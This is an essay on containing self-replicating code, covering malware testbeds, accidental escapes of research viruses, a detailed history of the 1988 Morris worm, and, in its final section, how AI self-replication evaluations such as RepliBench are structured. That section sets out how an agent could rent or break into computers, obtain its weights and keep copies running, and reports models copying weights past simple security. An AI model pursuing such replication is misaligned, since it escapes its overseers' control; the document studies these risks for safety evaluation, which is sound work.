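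Early malware work on DETER mostly used simulated worms, which imitated a worm's spread but exploited no real flaw, so they could not have infected an ordinary computer even if they had escaped. They were good for studying how an outbreak would load a network or how well a defence would slow it. But they could do only what their programmers had already thought of, so researchers could not have used them to discover Storm's attacks on web servers.

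Kreibich and colleagues counted DETER among the systems that kept malicious traffic off the internet entirely, which made them somewhat less realistic, and mentioned no leak from it. They noted that experimenters and operators agreed on a containment policy for each experiment. According to an abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, containment has to start out strict because the host can assume nothing about an experiment that may do anything, and so has to constrain it completely.

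Researchers at the institute that ran DETER later proposed a way to let live malware communicate from a public testbed. Alwabel, Shi and colleagues, in *Safe and Automated Live Malware Experimentation on Public Testbeds*, would treat each attempted connection as follows:

1. Block it, and check whether the malware stops or becomes less active as a result. If not, the connection can stay closed.
2. If the malware needs a reply, have a fake server send one that is valid but otherwise random.
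3. If that isn't enough, work out which parts of the reply the malware checks, and build a fake server that gets those parts right.
4. If nobody can forge the reply, let the connection out, watch for signs of harm and cut it off if any appear.

In a preliminary trial with 600 malware samples, 390 tried to reach another computer. These made more than 200 connections each on average, too many for a person to judge one by one. Most of the traffic was web requests and address lookups, so Alwabel and colleagues hoped a limited number of fake servers could handle much of it, although building them was still largely manual work.

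A fake server also makes results easier to reproduce. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti pointed out in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* that a sample's behaviour depends on outside servers the researcher does not control. The same bot may behave differently a week later because its botmaster has changed its orders.

### Opening one path at a time

A more realistic network connection usually puts other people at more risk, but how much realism an experiment needs depends on its question. To see how a worm spreads, researchers need vulnerable machines for it to infect, and these can be decoys. To study spam, they need to let the bot receive its orders, but they don't need to let any spam reach anyone. Opening more connections than the question requires adds risk and may not teach researchers anything more.

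An internet connection doesn't guarantee that malware will behave realistically. Rossow and colleagues ran 10,670 samples with filtered internet access, and only about 40% showed any network activity. Some malware depends on control servers that no longer work or that security organisations have taken over.

Containment can also change what the malware does. Vrable and colleagues noted that a botmaster can order a newly infected machine to attack another machine that the botmaster controls. If the attack never arrives, the infected machine is probably in a laboratory. A spammer could also mix a few private addresses into a mailing list and stop using any bot whose messages failed to reach them. Researchers who block this traffic lose the experiment but prevent harm to outsiders.

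GQ and the DETER proposal follow much the same rule. Every path starts closed, and researchers open one at a time, each for a stated reason. Stating the reason helps them notice when it no longer holds. GQ's researchers had allowed the test message because it seemed harmless, and they closed that path when the message turned out to have consequences. Even with this rule, Alwabel and colleagues conceded that no outgoing traffic is free of risk, since even a simple web request can be part of an attack if enough machines send it at once.

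The rule also depends on telling necessary traffic from harmful traffic. Kreibich and colleagues thought they could keep running malware safely until the two became too mixed to separate. AI agents already pose this difficulty, since an agent can use ordinary web requests both to read documentation and to break into a site.

### How many researchers described their containment

By 2011 researchers had several working examples of containment to follow, but few papers showed signs of it. Of the 36 papers that Rossow and colleagues surveyed, 28 needed a containment policy. (Some of the others did not because the researchers had recompiled the malware to control its network access.) Of those 28, 20 (71%) described no precautions, six met the standard, and two reported deliberately going without containment. Papers from leading conferences did only slightly better, with three out of 11 meeting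 the standard. The malware had internet access in about three-quarters of all 36 papers, so the missing descriptions cannot be explained by most of the experiments being offline.

Rossow and colleagues asked researchers to describe their containment policy and explain how it might have affected the results, and ideally also to watch for breaches of their own containment and discuss them in print. Monitoring and reporting breaches would improve the record most, because readers cannot tell from a description of a filter how often it failed.

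A later review gives little sign of a large improvement. In *SoK*, Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues examined 84 papers, the newest from 2021. Safety or ethics came up in 46% of the papers on detecting malware, 35% of those that observed its behaviour and none of those on malware that evades analysis. Most papers fell short even though the standard was looser than the earlier one, since a paper could count by discussing ethics without describing any containment. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier ones, and many of the papers date from the same years that Rossow and colleagues had covered, so the review cannot establish a trend.

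Alrawi and colleagues advised researchers to get their institution's approval, isolate the laboratory from real systems, offer the malware as few network services as possible and redirect its attacks. In their own experiment they filtered the traffic and also stopped each sample after two minutes, partly to limit any attacks on other systems. The time limit could not replace the filter, because although some of the worms that GQ caught would not have infected a second machine within two minutes, the fastest could have passed through more than 20 generations.

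## Accidental escapes of research code

In 1987, Tom Duff's test virus escaped from one machine at Bell Laboratories in a routine software update. Unlike the researchers at GQ, who chose which paths out of the laboratory to open, Duff did not control how the virus got out. This is the best-documented accidental release of research code. Duff gave dates and counts for each trial, and two colleagues whose machine was infected gave their own account.

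### Four slow months at Bell Laboratories

Duff's virus was 331 bytes long and copied itself into unused space inside program files, which kept working. Of the 509 suitable programs that Duff checked, 319 had enough room for it. When someone ran an infected program, the virus searched only that person's current directory and infected any program there that the person had permission to change. It did no deliberate damage.

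Duff hoped to follow the virus from a few copies until it had infected nearly everything it could. He planted it three times:

| Date (1987) | Where Duff planted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 14 users' private directories on a machine called Arend, under a name that someone might run by mistake | By 11 July it had spread only among Duff's own files |
| 11 July | Two directories on Arend, inside copies of echo, a common command that repeats text | Users ran it three times, infecting four files |
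| 10 September | 48 directories on Coma, the centre's busiest machine, again inside echo | 36 more files on Coma in two days, and 466 infected files on 46 systems by 18 September |

In the May trial, only one regular user of Arend besides Duff received a copy, and that person never ran it. In July the two planted copies produced four new ones, a reproduction number of 2, but those four had produced no further copies by 10 September. Duff concluded that he had been too timid, so he planted more copies in a busier place.

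One of the files infected on the second day in September was wc, a word-counting command that someone had just compiled. The laboratory's distribution system then sent the infected file to 45 other systems. The 48 infected files that Duff planted had produced only 11 copies on their first day.

Duff attributed most of the rapid spread to this shipment, so the total of 466 files is a poor measure of how fast the virus would have grown by itself. He had wanted to measure that growth, but his colleagues were unwilling to let the experiment continue.

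### A cure that crashed the machines

Duff wrote a program that examined every file on a machine and repaired infected programs so that they skipped the virus when they started. The disabled virus stayed in the file and happened to make the program immune to reinfection, since a new copy would have needed the same space.

The cure needed unlimited rights to read every file. The distribution system let certain users, including Duff, run any program with those rights on every machine it served. He sent the cure to about 50 machines, and 16 or so crashed within minutes, including the one he was using. When it restarted, he ran the cure again and crashed another 16. He decided that he must be the cause only after a third attempt. The cure was reading a special file, and a bug in the operating system made the machine crash about one time in three when that file was read.

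The virus had mostly slowed commands, so the cure did far more visible harm. Testing the cure on one machine first would have missed the bug two times out of three. Testing it on five would have had an 87% chance of causing at least one crash (1 − (2/3)<sup>5</sup>).

Because of this and similar problems, cleaning took about two weeks. Copies of the virus also remained on the laboratory's backups, which were on write-once optical disks and could not be erased. Another outbreak occurred almost a year after the experiments ended, and the backups were suspected because nobody had another explanation.

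### The machine that the cure missed

Doug McIlroy and Jim Reeds were using a machine called Giacobini to build a more secure version of Unix. On 14 October, nearly four weeks after Duff had stopped the experiment, they switched on the new system's protections for the first time, and programs soon began to crash. They had never heard of the experiment (McIlroy, 2017, *TUHS Digest, Vol 24, Issue 72*) and assumed they had misconfigured something.

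Two days later, Reeds described the search in an email that Duff printed. Commands had become several seconds slower, and Reeds blamed the new security features. He had been changing the core of the operating system, so he also assumed that his own bugs were causing the crashes. After a night and a half of work, he realized that a virus was trying to write to the login program, which he had just marked as unchangeable. By then dozens of files were infected, and the virus was running with full rights.

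The protection that exposed the virus was a general rule about which files a program may change, so it worked even though nobody was looking for a virus. The discovery surprised Duff, who thought he had eradicated the virus, according to a message from McIlroy quoted in *Thompson trojan put into practice* (McVoy, 2021).

Accounts differ on how the machine Giacobini caught the virus and missed the cure. Duff thought the machine had probably accepted the infected wc but not the cure. McIlroy wrote in 2017 that it was not on the distribution list, which would mean the virus arrived some other way. In tmp.0ut's October 2025 interview, *Doug McIlroy*, he said that the machine was connected when the virus spread and disconnected when the cure was distributed. The dates on the infected files might have settled the question, but Reeds had altered them in his hurry to disinfect.

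Duff put the total loss at a few hours of co-workers' time and a couple of damaged scripts. That seems too low, since Reeds alone lost more than a night's work.

### A second virus gets loose

A second virus, which Duff wrote as an example for his paper, damaged the scripts. It used ordinary Unix commands, so it could run on most Unix machines, not only on a VAX. It searched several shared directories as well as the current one.

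A virus got loose on Duff's machine while he was debugging it. Within an hour it had infected about 140 files, and several copies were searching for more to infect. The machine's load, roughly the number of programs running or waiting to run, rose to about 17; it was normally no higher than 1.25. Duff had to stop the machine in the middle of a working day and spend three hours cleaning its disks, which annoyed about ten co-workers. He felt extremely lucky that the virus had not reached the network.

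Duff already had a warning, because his first virus had also spread accidentally among his own files during testing. McIlroy was more careful with a similar virus in *Virology 101*, his companion to Duff's paper. He left it untested "for good cause" and warned readers that a copy might reach a backup disk.

Like the shipment of wc, the debugging accident was an accidental release, since Duff had not meant to let the second virus spread.

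### ANIMAL, a game that distributed itself

In January 1975 John Walker was working for a large engineering company that had a Univac mainframe. He had written a popular guessing game called ANIMAL and was tired of mailing tapes to everyone who wanted it. *The Animal Episode* describes his solution, a routine that ran in the background while someone played. It searched every directory the player could use and added the game to any that had no copy or only an older one. Once a user with special rights played, the routine copied the game into the system library, where everyone could use it.

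About a week after Walker released the game in San Francisco, it was well established on a company machine near Washington, D.C. People had carried it there on tapes they were exchanging anyway. Some engineers there started programs by typing the name of a directory, which ran whatever had arrived in it most recently. An engineer trying to run a thermal design program might therefore start the game instead and be asked to think of an animal.

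Within about a month ANIMAL had reached many Univac sites, and it soon got into the company's software development centre in Minnesota. Several people told Walker that Univac had sent them the game on its official distribution tapes, though he never confirmed this.

Walker's release was an uncontained experiment. He wanted to distribute the game and to make managers think about what a malicious program could have done, though most of them were only amused. If the story about the tapes is true, Univac also released the game by accident.

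According to a popular legend, someone got rid of ANIMAL with a second program that replaced every copy and later deleted itself. Walker wrote that his colleagues had only discussed doing this. He had objected that such a program would probably miss some copies, especially on archive tapes, and that a single remaining copy could start the spread again.

ANIMAL stopped spreading because Univac released a new operating system in 1976. Before copying the game, Walker's routine checked the system's tables to make sure it would not damage anyone's files. The new release changed the format of those tables, so the checks always failed and the routine stopped making copies, though the game still worked.

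### Apple II viruses and a broken quarantine

In the early 1980s, Joe Dellinger, a student at Texas A&M University, wanted to see how quickly a virus would spread through his own Apple II floppy disks under normal use. He planned to keep the disks in strict quarantine. He intended the virus to cause no symptoms and only to copy itself, check for problems and count the generations.

Dellinger (1987), in *An ancient computer virus*, wrote that several friends let the virus escape before he had perfected it. In a fuller account from 1991, he said the first version had obvious symptoms but probably never escaped. The second appeared to have none, so some friends deliberately infected their own disks as part of the test. One of them then moved to the University of Illinois and took copies along.

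At Illinois, pirated copies of the game *Congo* began to show smeared graphics. Players looked for a working copy to duplicate, but each one they found soon failed too. The virus had made the disk operating system 256 bytes too large, according to Apple II History's *Viruses*. Dellinger's group handed out a removal program as a cure for the graphics problem. They worried that the virus would spread faster than the cure, so they also released a third version of the virus to displace the second.

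This seems to have worked, and Dellinger heard no more until about 1985, when someone else's virus was erasing disks at Illinois. Some disks crashed instead, which saved their contents. Investigators found that these disks already carried Dellinger's third virus, which nobody there had noticed before.

Dellinger's second virus escaped accidentally when friends carried it past the quarantine. A stronger technical barrier around his own disks would not have helped once his friends had copies. The third was an uncontained experiment on other people's disks, though it was meant to repair the earlier mistake. It had a generation counter but no way to send the count back to Dellinger, so in 1991 he was still asking strangers to look for the virus on their old disks.

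### Creeper was a demonstration

Bob Thomas wrote Creeper, often listed among the first viruses, in 1971 at the research company BBN to demonstrate a system that let running programs move between computers. Kopriva (2021), in *50 years of malware?*, found that the original Creeper removed itself from each machine as it left, so there was only ever one copy. The better-sourced accounts don't describe it multiplying until it crowded out useful programs, as some versions of the story do. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson later wrote the version that could copy itself.

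In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, Tomlinson said that Creeper caused no unintended problems. The team ran it only a few times, mostly on its own machines, and it could have visited at most 28 computers. Tomlinson said that the other machines' operators were collaborators, and that BBN had needed their permission to install the system Creeper used.

Creeper ran only on machines that had the system it needed, with their operators' agreement, so it wasn't an escape or an uncontained experiment. Tomlinson was recalling his own work after more than 40 years, and Kopriva relied partly on his word, so small problems may have gone unrecorded.

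### How research code gets out

Duff's virus, ANIMAL and Dellinger's second virus all travelled through channels people already trusted, such as software updates, exchanged tapes and copies of games from friends. Duff advised distributors to ship only clean, newly compiled programs, because versions used for testing might be infected. But the infected copy of wc was newly compiled and had picked up the virus before it was shipped, so the distributor also needed to check the file just before sending it, for example against a copy compiled on a separate machine.

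Duff also proposed that Unix withdraw a program's permission to run whenever its file changed. The infected wc would then have stopped working until someone approved it again. He expected that nobody would test the idea, because it would inconvenience his co-workers.

Some of the accidents happened because people tested code on machines that others were using. The PARC worm, for example, malfunctioned on colleagues' computers. Duff argued that security researchers cannot reasonably experiment except on live systems. This is a fair argument for studying how users' habits spread a virus, though Fred Cohen had estimated the same thing from records of program sharing. But it is a poor reason to debug on a shared machine, where an unexpected result can disrupt other people's work.

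A simpler mistake took down the internal network of the computer maker DEC in 1980. Winalski (2017), in *Happy birthday, Morris Worm!*, recalled writing a script to map the network by copying itself to each neighbouring machine and running there. He forgot that if one machine is a neighbour of another, the reverse is also true, so the script could return to machines it had already visited. Three spare computers, each connected to the other two, would have exposed the mistake, because the number of new copies would have doubled with every round. (Winalski said that Robert Tappan Morris, author of the 1988 worm, heard about this as an intern at DEC.)

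A slow start can also mislead an experimenter. The quiet months led Duff to plant more copies of his virus on a busier machine without first closing the distribution route, though he never claimed they proved the virus safe. Dellinger's friends relied more directly on an early result when they infected their disks because the second virus had shown no symptoms.

Waiting before running new software may work against viruses with obvious symptoms, but it may not help much against others. Duff relayed Bill Cheswick's suggestion that people wait about six weeks before running software from public bulletin boards, so that somebody else would find any virus first. However, none of the 14 people in Duff's first trial noticed anything in seven weeks, and Dellinger's third virus went unnoticed for much longer.

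Cleaning up requires a list of every place the code may have reached. Tomlinson had one for Creeper because only about 28 machines could run it. His Reaper program could visit them all and stop any copies, unless part of the network was disconnected. Duff sent his cure through the distribution system, which did not reach every infected machine, and even a complete list of machines would have left out the backups.

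Around 1975 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, modified a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program. The modified compiler secretly added a back door to the login program and inserted its own modifications into each new version of the compiler. Another Bell Laboratories group took a copy. McIlroy told tmp.0ut that the group had found it in Thompson's home directory, and that Thompson told them to remove it when they called him. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) reports that Thompson said he had got somebody to steal it "in a very controlled sense". The release was accidental by McIlroy's account but a deliberate experiment on colleagues by Thompson's.

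According to Cox, all the accounts agreed that the compiler went no further than that group. But its source code sat unnoticed on a tape that a colleague gave to a Unix archivist in 1997, and the archivist put the tape's contents online in 2023.

ANIMAL stopped spreading when its operating system changed, and Dellinger thought his virus had probably died out for a similar reason. His virus infected only disks with the standard Apple II operating system, which became rarer in the mid-1980s as people adopted improved versions. Both programmers had restricted copying to conditions they understood, to protect other people's files. These restrictions also ended the spread without anyone having to find every copy. The expiry date in Calgary's student viruses was meant to do the same.

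## The Morris worm of 1988

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet, which at the time linked about 60,000 computers. Like the worms at Xerox PARC, it had a built-in limit on the number of copies, and the limit failed within hours. Morris had no stop signal like PARC's and no permission to use the machines.

### From release to clean-up

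The worm ran only on VAX and Sun-3 computers with Berkeley's version of Unix. It got in through flaws in two common network programs, guessed passwords, and arrangements that let users of one machine log in to another without a password. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) says several people had already told Berkeley about one of the flaws. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* says an administrator at Santa Cruz had warned Berkeley about the other.

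Accounts differ on when the worm started. Cornell's mail logs show tests from 19 October and a test or launch at 5:02 p.m. on 2 November that infected a second Cornell machine two minutes later. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that the university's commission of inquiry put the release shortly after 7:26 p.m. The FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) gives the time as about 8:30 p.m. and the source as a computer at MIT. That computer's system logging had been broken for two weeks, and its login record mysteriously disappeared the next morning.

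The later times are firmer:

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November, about 9 p.m. | Stanford and the Rand Corporation are among the first sites infected |
| 11:40 p.m. | MIT's Media Lab disconnects from the campus network |
| 11:49 p.m. | The worm reaches the University of Utah's main computer science machine |
| 3 November, 1:06 a.m. | The Utah machine reaches its maximum of 100 active processes and becomes unusable |
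| 2:28 a.m. | Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center posts a warning |
| 3:34 a.m. | A friend of Morris posts an anonymous warning, which gets stuck on the way |
| 5:58 a.m. | Berkeley posts a repair for the first flaw |
| 11:30 a.m. | The Defense Communications Agency cuts the mail links between Milnet, a military network, and the Arpanet |
| 10:18 p.m. | Berkeley posts a repair for the second flaw |
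| 4 November, morning | Teams at MIT and Berkeley have decoded most of the worm |
| Evening | Most sites are free of it |

### The limit on copies

Morris wanted one copy on each machine, according to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeal ruling in his criminal case. Extra copies would slow a machine down and draw attention to the worm. A new copy was therefore supposed to check for an existing one:

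1. The new copy tried to connect to another copy on the same machine.
2. If one answered, the two exchanged fixed numbers to confirm that both were copies of the worm.
3. Each then sent the other a random number, and the two numbers together decided which copy had to quit.
4. The loser marked itself to quit later. The winner stayed and answered the next arrival.

An administrator could have exploited this check by running a fake copy that always won. Morris foresaw this, so he made about one in seven new copies skip the check and keep running indefinitely. The ruling instead describes the worm as copying itself on every seventh "yes", which gives the same rate.

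If 100 copies reach an infected machine, about 86 check for another copy, and about 14 skip the check and never quit. If the check works perfectly, only one copy survives among the 86 and the original, so the machine ends up running about 15 copies. After 700 arrivals, it would have about 100 permanent copies. If only one in 1,000 copies had skipped the check, this growth would have been slower but still uncapped, because permanent copies would have kept accumulating as more copies arrived.

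Morris relied on restarts to clear the worm's permanent copies. The worm died when a machine shut down, which the court said typically happened every week or two. If a machine restarted every ten days and copies reached it once a day, it would accumulate only one or two permanent copies between restarts. But Seeley reported that one site at Utah suffered nearly 150 attacks through the mail program alone on 3 November. If all of them had succeeded, they would have left about 21 permanent copies.

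Extra copies also made reinfection more frequent, because each one attacked other machines in its own random order. If a local network has 15 vulnerable machines and all are infected, a copy that breaks into each of the other 14 once leaves two new permanent copies on average, so the reproduction number for permanent copies is 2. An epidemic normally slows when it runs out of uninfected hosts, but the worm could keep multiplying on machines it had already infected.

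The one-in-seven rule, which Morris added to make the worm harder to kill, also weakened the closest thing the worm had to a stop signal. An administrator could have installed a fake copy that always won, making every arriving copy that checked for others quit on that machine.

### Other faults in the check

The people who took the worm apart found that the check often failed even when a copy made it:

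- *It came too late.* A new copy tried to infect another machine before it checked whether it was a duplicate.
- *Losers stayed on.* A copy that had to quit first collected lists of machines and users, tried the obvious passwords, and then tried at least ten words from its dictionary against every account. It went on attacking other machines in the meantime.
- *Simultaneous arrivals missed each other.* If several copies reached a clean machine within about 5 to 20 seconds, none found an existing copy. One became the copy that answered later arrivals, and the others could no longer lose a draw.
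- *A slow machine broke the check.* Copies waited only a limited time for each other's numbers. If the answer was late, the new copy carried on, so overload made further overload more likely.
- *New copies had no history.* They did not inherit their parent's list of infected machines, so they often attacked the parent's machine. Old copies also cleared their own lists every 12 hours.

In *The Internet Worm*, Spafford (1989) thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload. Figures from Utah suggest that the other faults mattered at least as much early on. The machine there reached 100 active processes 77 minutes after it was first infected. For the rule alone to produce 100 permanent copies in that time, about nine new copies would have had to arrive every minute. More likely, many of the processes were copies that had not yet quit, copies that had slipped past the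 check, and compilers building new ones.

### Load and damage

The worm stopped machines by using up their processor time, memory and room for new processes. It contained no instructions to delete or alter anyone's files. At Utah an administrator killed all the copies on the main machine at 1:20 a.m., but 21 minutes later its load was 27, when the usual evening load was 0.5 to 2. Restarting a machine helped for only a few minutes, until its neighbours infected it again.

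In addition to the load from its running copies, the worm had a bug that left temporary files on busy machines. One machine at Utah accumulated 13 megabytes of them in five and a half hours. Computers of other types could not run the worm, but some slowed down anyway because it tried to build itself on them.

In eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, Spafford said that the worm took systems down "from load" and didn't really damage them. They escaped damage only because Morris had chosen to leave out code that would have caused it. Experts told the GAO, Congress's auditor, that a slightly different program could have erased files, or changed them for weeks without anyone noticing (*Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management*, 1989).

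### How many machines

Nobody counted the infected machines. The usual figure of 6,000 comes from a television interview on the Thursday evening, in which two MIT officials said that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000. Reporters applied the 10% to all 60,000. Eichin and Rochlis, of the MIT team, called the percentage "a pure guess" that had seemed reasonable at the time.

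Even if the guess was right for MIT, other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network told the GAO that 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. That survey is better evidence than the extrapolation, though it depended on who replied. According to a message from Stanford, the campus had about 2,500 Unix machines and the worm had reached most of them. If all 2,500 were of the vulnerable types, Stanford alone would nearly reach the top of the Harvard range. The total was probably in the thousands, but the evidence does not support a more exact number.

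The cost is just as uncertain. The same Harvard researcher put it between $100,000 and $10 million. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated its own loss at $100,000 and NASA Ames at $72,500, mostly in staff time. Both estimates are above the appeal court's range for a single site, $200 to a little over $53,000.

### The warning that arrived late

When Morris saw how fast the worm was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard. Andy Sudduth posted an anonymous warning from there at 3:34 a.m., with three steps for keeping the worm out. Two of them dealt with the second flaw and one of the routes that used guessed passwords. Nobody fighting the worm had yet worked out the second flaw, and Berkeley did not post a repair for it until almost 19 hours later.

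Few people saw Sudduth's message in time, because it had to pass through a mail computer that its operators had shut down to fight the worm. Eichin and Rochlis wrote that this delayed the message by 20 hours, but the time stamps they printed show nearly 47 hours, which agrees with Seeley's "almost two days". The PARC stop packet had gone straight to the running copies, whereas Sudduth's message needed a working mail system and then an administrator at each site who would read it, believe it and act on it.

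### Disconnecting from the network

Many sites turned off their mail or disconnected from the network. Turning off mail did little to stop the worm, which had other ways in, and it cut off email for both the site and anyone whose messages passed through it. Full disconnection kept the worm out but also prevented sites from receiving fixes over the network. The Media Lab told its users that mail would stay off until someone found a way of killing the worm and "telling everyone how to do it without using email". Some sites were still disconnected more than three weeks later.

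MIT as a whole and Berkeley stayed connected, which Eichin and Rochlis said made it possible for the two institutions to work together. They concluded that sites which disconnected at the first sign of trouble had hurt themselves and everyone else. This criticism is fair for sites that could help with the analysis or passed on other people's mail. A small site with no Unix expert had less to contribute and may have been better off offline for a day, but it needed another way to receive the repairs. People who knew whom to call could use the telephone, but they could not always tell who was on the other end. When MIT called Berkeley before dawn on Friday to exchange code, the person who answered had to be persuaded that the caller was not the worm's author.

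### Taking the worm apart

The MIT and Berkeley teams had copies of the running program but not its source code, the readable text it was built from. They reconstructed the source mostly by hand, dividing the routines among themselves and swapping results. According to Seeley, the final version had over 3,200 lines. By Friday morning the teams could say that the worm was not destroying data and was not programmed to do so later.

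MIT also ran the worm to observe it. The team placed two workstations and a monitoring computer behind a bridge, a device that separates one part of a network from another, and called this the "virus net". The setup let them see which machines the worm attacked and how. They considered disconnecting it completely, but the workstations depended on file servers and other services elsewhere on the network, and the team did not want to spend time building replacements. They said they could have done so had they judged the risk of infecting other machines too great. The worm had already spread across the Internet, so one more leak would have mattered little, and partial isolation was easier to justify than it would have been a week earlier.

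### The argument over the source code

Most of the groups that reconstructed the source decided not to publish it. Eichin and Rochlis wanted everyone to know how the worm worked, and their paper describes it routine by routine. But they thought writing a new worm from a description took far more skill than adding a destructive line to the finished source and recompiling it. The MIT team planned to reconsider publication once sites had repaired the flaws. Jerry Saltzer, an MIT professor, argued that the source should eventually be public.

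Reynolds (1989) reports in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* that Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility called the effort to conceal technical descriptions short-sighted. That is a good objection to secrecy about the flaws, but MIT's policy largely addressed it. Seeley gave a better reason to doubt that secrecy would achieve much: thousands of computers had copies of the worm by then.

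On 9 November a programmer at Purdue University offered colleagues a listing of the worm's disassembled machine instructions. The National Computer Security Center, a government body, pressed Purdue until the university deleted the file. Eichin and Rochlis thought the Center had worried about the wrong thing, since any infected site could easily produce such a listing, while the reconstructed source code was much easier to modify and run. A partial reconstruction had already gone out to a mailing list, though it sat in a mail queue for several days.

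Waiting for repairs was sensible because they were slow to arrive. More than a month after the worm, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied them. In November and December, intruders broke into several sites through a different flaw, for which Berkeley had sent out a repair in October. The GAO pointed out that publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw is, so sites need to install the repair before attackers exploit the flaw.

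### The founding of CERT

The National Computer Security Center held a meeting about the worm on 8 November. Attendees concluded that personal contacts among Unix experts had stopped it, and recommended a permanent crisis centre. Nobody set one up until after 29 November, when an intruder broke into a Milnet machine and officials again cut the links between Milnet and the Arpanet. The Defense Communications Agency described the disconnection as a test, which added to two days of rumour.

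The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, then founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to security emergencies on the Arpanet and Milnet. Spafford welcomed CERT but noted that it had no responsibility for the Internet's other networks. It was also recruiting its technical advisers from federal agencies and government-funded laboratories, although university researchers had done most of the work against the worm.

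### What Cornell and the courts established

Cornell's commission found that Morris had acted alone and with "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences, but it could not establish his motive. Morris declined to be interviewed, on his lawyer's advice, and the commission failed to reach his friend Paul Graham, who had emailed him a week before the release to ask for news of "the brilliant project". The commission suggested that Morris might have been so absorbed in the program that he had no clear purpose. It did not blame him for failing to report the flaws he had found, because his teachers and fellow students had given him no clear guidance on whether to do so.

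Some people believed that the worm had escaped during a test. Spafford thought an accidental start unlikely, because starting the worm required a complicated command and the program had no way to stop its own spread. He was equally doubtful of claims that it was a harmless experiment, since Morris had not yet explained himself. Eichin and Rochlis saw a hint of haste in the code, because Morris had left in the descriptive names of many routines. Morris may well have released the worm on purpose but before it was ready.

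The appeal ruling gives the clearest account of Morris's aims. He wanted to show how poor network security was, and he designed the worm to spread widely while using little computer time. He released it at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. In this account, he intended the break-ins and the spread, but overloaded the computers because he miscalculated.

The jury could convict Morris without deciding whether he had meant to overload anything. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as Congress amended it in 1986, covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes damage or prevents their use, resulting in a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the harm as well as the access. A House committee had described the offence as "malicious damage", which gave his argument some support.

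The court rejected this argument mainly because of the law's history. The 1984 version put the word "knowingly" before both the access and the harm. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only once, before the access. Congress said it wanted to protect people who got into someone else's files by mistake, which is a concern about access.

Morris also argued that he had merely gone beyond the access he was allowed, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court answered that he had used flaws in the network programs instead of their intended functions, and that the worm guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. It upheld his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

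In a 1996 case, another appeal court also refused to read a requirement of intent to cause damage into the 1994 version of the same provision (Kerr 2003). A later version, in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, makes intentionally causing damage a separate offence, alongside intentional access. Under the law applied to Morris, a researcher who released a worm without permission could not escape liability by showing that they meant it to be harmless.

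### What a closed test network would have shown

The Morris worm was an experiment run without containment, rather than an escape from containment. Even if the first infections at Cornell were a test that went further than Morris expected, the test machines were connected to the Internet.

The worm was also a poor experiment. About one copy in 15 was apparently meant to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, which might have let Morris count infections, though the purpose may have been to mislead investigators. A bug stopped any byte from being sent, and nobody found a program at Berkeley to receive one. Morris would therefore have learned little about the spread beyond what everyone else could see.

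In January 1989 the Internet Activities Board, which oversaw the network's technical development, called negligence in Internet-wide experiments "irresponsible and unacceptable". It said researchers had to take great care with such experiments because they could affect every user, but it did not rule them out.

Morris would have found the fault if he had run the worm on a dozen or so vulnerable machines, connected only to one another, and counted the copies on each every few minutes to see whether the number levelled off. A run of more than 12 hours would also have shown what happened when old copies cleared their lists and attacked the same machines again. The test would have shown copies accumulating on each machine, which was reason enough not to release the worm, although it could not have measured how often copies would reach a machine on the real Internet, which was what he underestimated.

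Morris could have found part of the problem without a live worm. Eichin and Rochlis reproduced the failures of the worm's check for other copies on a test setup, using a program that only checked for other copies and answered their checks. Later worm testbeds had hundreds of machines, but during the outbreak MIT built its virus net from a few computers in a single evening.

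## How AI replication tests are run and contained

Most researchers who test whether AI agents can copy themselves start with a closed network, which Robert Tappan Morris did not use for his worm. Unlike the worm, an agent works out its own methods during the run, so nobody can list beforehand everything the containment has to stop.

### The four jobs

The UK AI Security Institute published a widely cited set of replication tests in 2025. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, divided autonomous replication into four jobs:

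- *Getting resources.* The agent needs a computer for its copy. It can rent one, which takes money and an account, or break into one.
- *Obtaining the weights.* Anyone can download public weights. An agent whose weights are secret has to get them off its developer's servers.
- *Starting a copy.* The agent has to get the model and its harness running on hardware it may never have used before.
- *Keeping it running.* The copy has to last for a long time, through crashes and attempts to remove it.

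The agent must complete all four jobs, so if it succeeded at each one 80% of the time, it would finish the whole sequence only 41% of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>). Some tests score the jobs separately, and others run the sequence from beginning to end.

### Testing the parts

*RepliBench* tested five leading models of the time on 86 tasks in 20 families, and concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating itself, though all were improving quickly. The models could rent computers from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model weights out past simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that companies run on new customers and to set up copies that would keep working.

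The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine at each family's highest difficulty. The scores measure the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds only 7% of the time reaches 50% if the attempts are independent. This is a reasonable measure for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but a poor one if a single failure gets its account closed.

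Air and colleagues cite the institute's report that models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, with no case of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

Component tests need less containment than the full sequence, because a run can end before there is a working copy.

### Testing the whole sequence

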